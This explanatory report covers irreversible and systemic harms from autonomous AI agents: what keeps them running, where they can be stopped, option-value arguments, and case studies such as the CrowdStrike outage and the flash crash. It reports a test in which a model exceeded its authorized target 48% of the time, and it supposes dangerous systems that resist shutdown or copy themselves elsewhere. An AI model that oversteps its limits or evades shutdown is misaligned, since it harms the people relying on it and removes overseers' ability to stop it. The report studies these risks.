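# Irreversible and systemic harms from autonomous AI systems: scale, control and shutdown

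## What autonomous AI systems are and what keeps them running

An autonomous AI system, or agent, is an AI model connected to software tools that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and update records. A chatbot does damage mostly when somebody acts on its output, for instance by running faulty code, whereas an agent can run the code itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agent products, draws this distinction. Because a trained model is a file, one company can run thousands of copies of the same agent at once. Researchers and governments therefore ask how much autonomous AI it would take to cause harm that spreads through society or that nobody can undo, and whether people could still shut such systems down. The answers depend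 on what an agent consists of and what it needs to keep running.

### From model to agent

A model turns an input, usually text, into an output. Developers build a network of simple processing units, feed it an enormous amount of data, and let a training procedure adjust the strength of the connections between the units until the outputs improve. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Each connection strength is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. Producing the file is the expensive part. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

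An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. All instances of a model use the same weights, but each works from the instructions it received, the documents it opened and the results of its earlier steps. Ending one instance leaves the others running.

On its own, a model only produces output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding scaffolding, ordinary software that reads the model's output, carries out any action it calls for, and returns the result to the model. These actions use tools such as a web browser, a command line, or stored notes that serve as memory.

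There is no agreed line between an agent and a chatbot. To be included in Staufer and colleagues' index, a product had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own without step-by-step instructions, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. It also needed write access to a computer and a choice of tools. Products that meet these conditions still vary widely in autonomy. ChatGPT Agent asks the user before it completes a purchase, while Perplexity's Comet browser runs to the end of a task with little chance for the user to step in. Many business agents start work when an email arrives or a database entry changes, with no person involved.

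An agent's access depends on its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that identify an account to other computers. The account's permissions determine what it may do, such as read a file, change it or pay a bill. An agent with a valid credential does not have to break into anything, because its request to the accounting system or the bank looks like any other request from that account.

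Permissions and instructions limit an agent in different ways. If an account lacks permission to delete files, the computer refuses the command. If the account has permission and the user has merely told the agent to leave the files alone, only the model's behavior protects them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model obeys limits set by instruction. The model is given a difficult or impossible task, and the test measures whether it goes beyond the target it was authorized to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a large improvement on one test, and the earlier figure suggests how weak an instruction can be as a limit when the agent's credentials allow more.

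### Why running a model is cheap

Training and running a model use the same kind of chip in very different amounts. Running a model takes fewer chips and fewer fast links between them, according to an engineering paper quoted in the notes in *Training vs inference*. The chips pass one request, or a small batch, forward through the network, whereas training has to pass a vast body of data through it and also work out, each time, how to adjust the weights.

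Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* estimates that developers train a modern language model on about 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and that each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use. Training therefore takes about as much computation as 30 trillion tokens of use. A long agent session using ten million tokens would need about one three-millionth of that. A rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* also implies that using a model takes far less computation than training it. The number of calculations in a single inference, meaning one use of the trained model, is close to the square root of the number in training. For a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, that is about 10<sup>13</sup>, or one ten-trillionth of the training total.

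Serving all of a model's users takes far more computing than running one copy. The first of these analyses took an early figure from OpenAI's chief executive, 100 billion tokens a day across all users, and found that a year of service used about as much computing as a year of training. The numbers are old and usage has grown since. Newer models also use more computing per task because they generate long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. It is still true that one copy takes little computing to run, while a very large number of copies takes as much as the training did.

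This has two consequences for anyone who wants to control such systems. First, a company with enough chips to train a leading model has enough to run a great many copies of it. In an example in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, doubling the computing power available to run a model doubles the number of copies. Second, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether US authorities could cut the power to an AI system, points out that the sites able to run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites able to train one. Watching the few largest data centers would catch most attempts to build a frontier model but could miss a running copy.

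### Hosted and downloadable models

Where a model's weights are stored determines who can withdraw it. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send requests over the internet through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore correct the model for everyone at once, close a customer's account, or take the model out of service.

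Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Researchers can examine the model, small firms can adapt it, and a hospital can use it without sending patient data to another company. But the developer cannot take the model back once people have downloaded it. Bengio and colleagues note that a hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove the file, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep it and pass it on. The developer also cannot make users install a correction, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so these problems are no longer limited to weak models.

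Some cases fall in between. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses its closed weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model and runs it on rented machines. The public cannot download this model, but the developer does not control how it runs and could not switch it off. Theft would have the same effect as publication, probably with fewer safeguards in place. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

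### One task, from the instruction to the data center

Suppose a clerk at a wholesale company asks an agent to find out why last month's supplier payments do not match the ledger, and to correct the entries. The agent product first checks that the clerk has a valid account and that the company has paid. The scaffolding, which may run on the clerk's laptop or a remote server, then combines the instruction, standing rules and a description of the available tools into a single text. It sends this text over the network to a data center, where the model's weights are stored in the memory of a group of chips.

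The model generates its reply token by token, in this case a request to open the ledger. The scaffolding carries out the request with a credential for the accounting system, adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. The next reply may request a bank statement, the one after that a search through old emails, and dozens of rounds later the system changes the ledger itself. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of a tool request, when it reaches a time or spending limit, or when somebody stops it.

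Between rounds, the model does nothing for this task. The scaffolding holds the record of the work so far and can continue by sending it to a different server or even a different model. So the agent has no single location, and it keeps running only as long as every item below is available.

| What the agent depends on | What it is for | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Without a copy to load, no instance can start | The developer, or anyone with a copy |
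| Scaffolding | Runs the loop and carries out each action | The maker of the agent product, or the customer |
| Chips | Do the calculations | The data center operator or cloud provider |
| Power | Runs and cools the chips | The utility and grid operator, and the data center for its backup supply |
| Network | Links scaffolding, model and tools | Internet carriers, exchanges, the data center |
| Accounts and credentials | Open the systems in which the agent acts | The customer, and each service that issued them |
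| Money | Pays for computing and outside services | The customer, its bank, the firms that send the bills |

Each row is a point at which someone could stop the agent, but the rows differ in how much else would stop. Canceling the credential for the ledger ends this one task and doesn't affect the wholesaler's other agents. Cutting power to the data center halts every customer's work there. If the developer withdraws a hosted model, all its instances stop at every company that uses it. Colgan and colleagues order such measures from monitoring up to disconnection from the electrical grid, and give a reason why each might fail.

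In an ordinary office, a more common problem is that different firms control different parts of the system. HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer chooses the triggers and permissions without being able to inspect the model. HubSpot, in turn, cannot foresee every use. Control of the underlying models, however, is highly concentrated. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents they studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a decision by one of three companies could halt a large share of them.

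In the same survey, 20 of the 30 products had a documented way for users to pause or stop the agent. The researchers found no such function for four products that act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. The researchers worked from public information up to the end of 2025. They opened accounts and used demos where they could but did not test how the agents behave, so they may have missed some stop functions. An undocumented function would still be of little use to someone who needs to stop an agent quickly.

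### Too fast to interrupt

A way to stop a machine helps only if somebody learns in time that it needs stopping. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, long before there were AI agents. He began with checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them. People might eventually work out why such a program made its moves, but perhaps only long after the game was over. Wiener worried about using a machine whose operation is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" until it has finished. In that case, he argued, people had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

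Wiener compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because no signals arrive about the position of the limbs. He also described a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have shut the factory down on any day of those six months, but the information came too late. Speed makes the problem worse, but a slow process like this one can also get out of control if nobody is watching it.

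### Agents in late 2026

Agents now work on the faster of Wiener's two time scales. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a series of measurements by an independent evaluation group, rates agents by the length of task they would complete half the time, measured in hours of a human expert's work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. By then the strongest agents had reached that limit, which is about two working days. The figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole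 result than when a program scores it.

Use of AI agents is growing very quickly from a small base. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users for Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. By the end of September, Codex and a newer product, ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million between them, compared with over 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). People are also giving agents more work at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage written largely by OpenAI staff, found that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. It also found that the share of individual users who had submitted a task that would take an experienced person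 over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year.

The evidence from companies is more mixed. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from large organizations said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. Trust in agents may even have slipped. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers firms that already deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of them let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July, though a change in who answered the survey may explain some of the drop. Firms that use AI also don't necessarily depend on it. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of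 nearly 6,000 executives early in the year, 69% of firms used AI in some form, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of those firms could probably have switched their AI off with little disruption, but this gets harder as they hand over more of their work.

Most agents in use today do work like keeping a clerk's ledger, and if one goes wrong, someone cancels its credential and repairs the entries. The dispute is about what would happen with many more agents, or much more capable ones. People disagree about how much autonomous AI it would take to do damage that matters to a whole society, and whether people could still stop it, given everything it depends on and everyone who would have to act. They also disagree about how anyone would know early enough for the knowledge to help.

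## What makes a harm irreversible

If an agent makes a wrong entry in a ledger, a clerk can correct it, and the company loses a little time. People can tolerate such mistakes because they can try a system out, see what goes wrong and fix it, but they get no second attempt after a mistake they cannot undo.

A harm is irreversible if no one in a position to act can undo it in time without an unacceptable burden. This definition leaves open how much burden is acceptable, who has to bear it and which deadline counts. People also use the word in several senses, and a harm may be irreversible in only some of them.

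### Four senses of the word

Some harms are physically impossible to undo. Nobody can revive a patient who died during a power cut, or replace the only measurements of a past earthquake if they are lost.

Other harms can be undone, but only at too high a cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that reversibility is usually a matter of degree, so one should ask what reversing an effect would cost. Restoring a lost forest, for example, is possible but sometimes prohibitively expensive. According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, a regrown forest may also look just like the old one but have different ecological features. Somebody therefore has to decide how closely it must match the original to count as restored. Compensation is a separate matter, because, as Sunstein points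 out, people will pay only so much to save a species but don't regard that sum as equivalent to the species.

A reversible failure can also cause irreversible harm if the repair comes too late. Engineers may need three days to restore a hospital's computer network, and a patient in surgery could die before they finish.

Economists often use "irreversible" to mean that a future choice has been lost, even if nothing bad has happened yet. A company that has spent money on advertising cannot get it back, whereas money in a bank account remains available for other uses. The company has given up the chance to wait for more information, and if bad news arrives, it can no longer choose to keep the cash.

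### Irreversible actions and irreversible effects

An action can be irreversible even if its effect can be reversed. The sender of a bank transfer may be unable to cancel it, but the recipient can send the money back. A reversible action can also have an irreversible effect. An operator who switches off a refrigerator full of vaccines can switch it on again the next day, but can't restore the vaccines that spoiled overnight. A rule that requires human approval only for commands that can't be undone would therefore cover the transfer but let an AI agent switch off the refrigerator without approval.

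How long a harm lasts is separate from how bad it is. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but hardly calls for special precautions. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* describes a Nazi-style regime that lasts for a decade. It would be horrible, and many individuals and persecuted groups would not survive it, but humanity as a whole could eventually recover. When someone asks an American court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop an activity, the harm has to be both irreparable and serious. Sunstein compares irreversibility to an amplifier, in that it makes a serious harm worse but doesn't make a trivial harm serious.

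### Five cases

Suppose the wholesaler's agent deletes the ledger instead of correcting it. If the company has a backup from the night before, staff can restore the file and re-enter one day's work, so the harm is reversible even though the command was not. This works only if the agent's credentials did not also allow it to delete the backup, and if staff finish the restoration before the next payments are due. Without a backup, the company might rebuild the ledger over several weeks from bank statements and suppliers' invoices, and whether the harm counts as irreversible then depends on how much that costs. A laboratory that has lost its only readings of a one-time event cannot rebuild them at all. It can also be unclear whether a repair has worked. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts some losses as irreparable because what can be done about them is not enough,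 and notes that outsiders may never be able to tell. A restored database with a few missing records could be such a case.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in practice, even though deleting every copy is physically possible. Whether publication does irreversible harm depends on how people use the model. If nobody uses it to hurt anyone, there is no harm to undo. If criminals use it to break into computers, software makers can repair the flaws it exploits. Help with making a biological weapon would be more worrying, because defenses could take much longer to build and the deaths would be permanent.

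A leaked secret cannot become secret again. If it is a password, its owner can change it in minutes, which makes the leaked one useless, though somebody may have used it first. A person whose medical history leaks can't change that history, and could face the threat of blackmail for years. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) mentions blackmail as one use of personal information taken in cyberattacks.

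Lasting dependence on a system becomes irreversible gradually. A city office that hands its building permits over to AI agents could return to manual work after a month. After ten years, the staff who knew the procedure may have left, and builders may expect an answer within the hour. The office could still go back, but doing so would have become harder every year, perhaps without anyone noticing.

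Reluctance to reverse course also makes a harm harder to undo. Sunstein discusses a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about a US law that makes agencies study environmental effects before they act. Breyer saw a danger in letting work begin before the study was complete, because of an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built." The study could then come too late to change the outcome, even though demolition was still possible. A slow loss of human influence over institutions could become hard to reverse in the same way.

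Human extinction is irreversible in all four senses, and no one would be left to attempt a repair. According to the OECD chapter, scientists may one day recreate extinct species. Doing so would not bring back the individuals who died. Extinction also differs from the other cases because no one could learn from it.

### Why it can pay to wait

In 1974 economists showed that keeping a future choice open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring highway around Paris that would run through public forests. In both cases, planners who replace the uncertain future benefits with their average will choose the irreversible step too often,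 even if they don't mind risk, because the average doesn't account for the chance to decide later with better information.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. There are two periods, and anyone who develops the land in the first cannot restore it in the second. At the start of the second period, the planner learns what development and preservation are really worth. A planner who has waited can then pick the better of the two in each case, whereas one who ignores the coming information picks whichever looks better on average. The gap between these is the option value:

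option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the uncertain payoffs from going ahead and from holding back, and E is the probability-weighted average. The gap is never negative because, on average, choosing after seeing the facts is at least as good as choosing before.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a system ready to deploy. There is a 0.9 probability that the system is safe and yields a benefit of 10, and a 0.1 probability that it is dangerous and does irreversible damage of 60. The company could instead wait a year and learn whether the system is safe, but a benefit next year is worth only 0.9 times as much as one today.

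| Choice | If the system is safe (0.9) | If it is dangerous (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to stop | +10 | −60 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | +10 a year later, worth 9 today | 0, since the company does not deploy | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Deploy now, with a working off switch | +10 | −5 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 |

Deploying now has a positive expected value, so a company that compared it only with never deploying would go ahead. Waiting is worth much more, because the company keeps nearly all of the benefit and avoids the damage. With a working off switch, though, deploying now is better than waiting. Both the switch and the delay let the company respond to bad news, but the delay gives up a year of benefits.

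Deploying now is better than waiting only if the off switch keeps the expected damage below 9. If the damage is 5 when the switch works and 60 when it fails, the switch must work about 93% of the time. That figure applies only to cases in which the system is dangerous, so a switch that works perfectly on safe systems but fails on those that resist or spread would not help.

Whether to wait depends on both the option value and what is lost by delaying. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing option value with the net benefit of waiting. In the example without a switch, the option value is 5.4 in today's terms and delay loses 0.3, so waiting is better by 5.1. With the switch, the option value is only 0.45 and delay loses 0.85, so acting now is better by 0.4. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible action can be right, but argued that its expected benefits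 should be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails."

The result also does not hold for every kind of decision. It is most secure when the choice is all or nothing, as in the example. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it applies more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. The option value also varies in size. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up a chance to learn came to more than 75% of what respondents would pay, but nobody has a comparable figure for deploying an AI system.

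### Objections to the argument

One objection is that every act is irreversible. Sunstein observes that time runs in one direction, so someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost those hours of work for good. Even if a government tears down a highway, it cannot change the fact that the highway once stood there. If the word applies to everything, we cannot use it to identify the risks that deserve more caution.

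Sunstein (2006) replies in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that whether an act is irreversible depends on how narrowly one describes it, and that people who worry about irreversible harm mean large, lasting changes for the worse. The definition used here similarly narrows the word to harms where no one can restore what matters at an acceptable cost and in time. This answers the objection but makes irreversibility partly a matter of judgment. A large company might regard a month of rebuilding its records as a nuisance, while the same month would bankrupt a small one. Sunstein also treats permanence and catastrophe as separate reasons for precaution. Permanence justifies paying for an option to prevent the harm later, while catastrophe justifies special measures against the worst case, partly because people tend to underrate very large losses and politicians tend to put off costs whose benefits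 lie far in the future.

A harder objection is that stopping also permanently destroys benefits, so either choice can cause irreversible loss. Sunstein gives the example of a court that blocks a logging road to protect a forest, which prevents the removal of diseased trees and lets the infection spread. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this argument to AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might find cures for disease and aging. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a risky operation but will die without it.

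In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it is launched and doesn't kill everyone. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%. When the calculation also allows safety work to reduce that risk over time, some delay is often best, typically a few years at most. If safety work progresses very slowly, an early launch can be better, because people die during the delay while the risk barely falls.

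The result depends heavily on whose losses count. Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse this stance all things considered. If future generations count, extinction destroys everything they might have had, while a delay deprives them of comparatively little. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects the case for speed even for people alive now. He is 58 and thinks the race toward superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65.

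Still, waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Someone who dies during the delay loses the benefits entirely. Bostrom warns that a short pause could also become a permanent ban, which would deny the benefits to everyone. In the numerical example, the discount of 0.9 represents all of these losses. If delay left only a third of the benefit or less, waiting would no longer be the better choice.

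Waiting may also produce no new information, in which case it gains nothing, as both Fisher and the OECD chapter acknowledge. In the example, a company that waits a year, learns nothing and deploys anyway gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, instead of the 3 it would have got by deploying at once. Even so, if the company would otherwise deploy on the old odds, a chance of only about 6% of finding out which case holds is enough to justify the wait. The chance of learning matters much more when delay reduces the payoff by a larger amount.

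Sometimes the only way to learn is to go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. They agree that this strengthens the case for some development, and add that much depends on how little development is enough to provide the information. For an AI system, a trial is a cautious step only if its damage stays in proportion to its size. Suppose a trial with a tenth of the intended users would reveal whether the system is dangerous. If the damage is also a tenth as large, running the trial and then deciding is worth about 7.6, far better than deploying fully at once. If even a small trial could set off the full damage of 60, for instance because the system could copy itself elsewhere, the plan is worth only about 2.2.

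Testing before deployment may avoid this problem. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after developers have built a highly capable system and before they release it, because they can then study the real system under controlled conditions. In many scenarios, he therefore favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing. The tests in his model can separate a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

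Good tests are also useless if the company deploys the system regardless of the results. Sunstein notes that people sometimes do better by giving up flexibility in advance, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast. A company that expects commercial pressure could bind itself in advance to stop if a test fails.

### Catastrophe without recovery

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord write about the most extreme irreversible harms, those that affect humanity's whole future. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would end intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential," and Bales adopts this definition for AI. Potential here means the good futures still open to humanity. A disaster can therefore kill a very large number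 of people without meeting either definition, if the survivors can eventually rebuild.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, divides existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity cannot escape. Extinction leaves a world without people. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never regain civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization continues in a terrible form with little or no value, for example under a permanent dictatorship.

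Recovery is much harder to rule out after a collapse or under a dictatorship than after extinction. After a collapse, it would depend on the survivors' knowledge and resources, and nobody could be sure for generations whether it was possible. A dictatorship could in principle fall on any day, so calling it permanent means predicting that every attempt to end it will fail. AI could make that prediction more plausible. Bales notes that states could use AI surveillance to enforce repressive laws and identify protesters, which would weaken one of the usual ways dictatorships end. Some definitions of loss of control involve a similar prediction, because they require that people can never regain control.

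When it is unclear whether recovery is possible, one option is to ask how likely it is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, propose a definition of existential catastrophe based on expected value, the average worth of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Under this definition, a collapse from which humanity had a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovering could count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that the best understanding of "potential" leads to the same result, so definitions based on potential and on expected value may differ less than they seem to.

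Both approaches require a judgment about which futures are valuable. *Democratising Risk* objects that this ties the study of existential risk to one group's values, and recommends studying the risk of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics. The objection is strongest for dystopia, since some people would welcome societies that others want to prevent. It is weaker for extinction, because people can agree on whether humanity has died out without agreeing on how much its future was worth.

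## What makes a harm systemic

A systemic harm spreads through connections or shared dependence, so that it exceeds the sum of separate failures. When a shared payment network fails and a thousand shops lose the same day's trade, customers have nowhere else to go and suppliers don't get paid. If those shops each lost a day to a burst pipe at different times of the year, plumbers and insurers could deal with them one at a time. A harm can also be permanent without spreading. A laboratory that loses its only readings of an earthquake will never get them back, but the laboratory next door can carry on as before.

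Whether a harm is systemic doesn't depend on its size. An explosion at a chemical plant can kill hundreds of people without affecting any other plant, so it is large but not systemic. A rumor that makes the people of one village empty its only bank causes a small systemic harm. As a rough test, a harm is systemic if the total loss would have been different had every part failed at a different time, out of contact with the others.

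### In finance and in EU law

In finance, systemic risk usually means the risk that trouble at one bank or in one market spreads until the financial system can no longer make payments or lend. A bank's connections matter as much as its size, because a small bank that owes money to many others can be more dangerous than a large one that owes little.

EU law uses the term differently. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models," meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into products that other companies build on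 it. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, traces such risks to "particularly high capabilities." Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

Suppose every bank in a country uses the same small program to score loan applicants, and an error makes it reject everybody. Lending stops nationwide, which bankers would call systemic. This is not a systemic risk under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, because the program does only one task, though other parts of the Act cover credit scoring. Now suppose a leading general-purpose model, available through hundreds of products, helps someone make nerve gas and kill many people at a railway station. That risk fits the Act's definition, but it is not systemic in the financial sense, because the harm does not pass from one institution to another. The Act and the EU's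 Code of Practice for developers therefore direct attention to the most capable models, although weak software that everyone uses can be just as systemic in the sense used here.

### Common cause

Harm can become systemic through four mechanisms: common cause, contagion, feedback and dependence. Most real events combine at least two of them.

A common cause produces failures in many places at once, even if those places have no contact with each other. Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, 10 agents fail per day, whether or not they share a model. If the faults are independent, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. On most days between 7 and 13 agents fail, and the chance of 30 or more failing is below one in a million. If all the firms use one model and the fault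 lies in that model, all 1,000 agents fail together on an average of one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

| | Independent faults | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 99 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1% |
| Average number left without help, if repair crews can rescue 50 firms a day | practically zero | 9.5 |

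The last row shows why the average is misleading. Repair crews who can rescue 50 firms a day almost never fall behind when faults are independent, but when all 1,000 firms fail together, 950 have to wait. The long-run number of failures is the same in both cases, so all of the extra harm comes from their timing.

If the firms divide evenly among three models with independent faults, the chance that all the firms fail falls to one in a million, but the chance that at least a third of them fail rises to about 3%. This is close to the real situation, since almost all the agent products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed rely on three families of models. However, the three developers train their models in similar ways, so the faults may not be independent.

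A shared model can also cause problems when no agent malfunctions. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. The agents couldn't see each other's choices. They had identical prompts, which in one version included a record of a recent success at A. When all nine chose A, they completed six jobs and left B idle. Each had a sensible reason to choose A, but they could have completed eight jobs only if some had chosen B. If they had known the capacities and each had picked A at random with a probability of 81%, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

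### Dependence and the CrowdStrike outage

When a system fails, dependence spreads the loss to the people who relied on it. Dependence can also make operators reluctant to switch off a system that is doing damage. A software fault in July 2024, which involved no advanced AI, shows how far dependence can spread a loss.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and receives frequent updates over the internet. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes of July 19, 2024 to a mismatch between one part of the software, which was built to take 21 input values, and another, which supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because no update had used the 21st value. The file the company sent out that day did, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

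CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then the file had crashed millions of machines, and withdrawing it did not repair them. GeekWire reported that the fix involved starting a machine in safe mode and deleting the file. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of the Windows machines that ran the software were back online.

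Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were broad because many of those devices belonged to companies that run critical services. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), an insurance firm's estimate from the following week, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The outage hit a quarter of these companies. All six airlines in the Fortune 500 were hit and together lost about $860 million, while 130 manufacturers together lost only $36 million. The estimate excludes losses to passengers and patients.

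A common cause stopped the machines, rather than one infecting another, and the loss spread because others depended on them. For AI agents, this suggests that market share is a poor guide to how much harm a model's failure would do, since a model with a small share could still be used by every airline. It also shows a risk of hosting, because a developer that can change a model for all its customers at once can break it for all of them as well as correct it.

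CrowdStrike now releases such files to small groups of machines first, and AI developers can do the same with a new model. A gradual release catches faults that appear immediately, as the crash did. But the mismatch that caused the crash had been in the software since February and did no harm until an unusual file arrived. A model with a fault that appears only in rare situations could pass through every stage undetected.

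### Contagion, feedback and the flash crash

In contagion, one failure causes others. If every failure leads to r further failures on average, the first causes r, those cause r², and so on. When r is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and 20 when r is 0.95. When r is 1 or above, the chain may continue until there are no firms left to reach. When r is close to 1, a few extra connections can therefore turn a minor chain of failures into a disastrous one. Among AI agents, a mistake could spread this way when one agent's output becomes another's input.

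Feedback occurs when an effect strengthens its own cause. Both mechanisms were at work in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Markets were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the regulators (Chilton, 2010). At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to the official investigation quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues).

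High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began to sell them, often to one another. Trading volume rose sharply. The program measured only volume, so it sold faster, although much of the new trading was the same contracts changing hands. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this sped up the sale and probably increased its effect on prices. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

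The fall spread to the stock market as traders who profit from price differences bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares and funds. The Dow Jones index of US shares dropped by nearly 1,000 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

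At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 most securities had returned to normal levels. The exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades, in 286 securities, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator.

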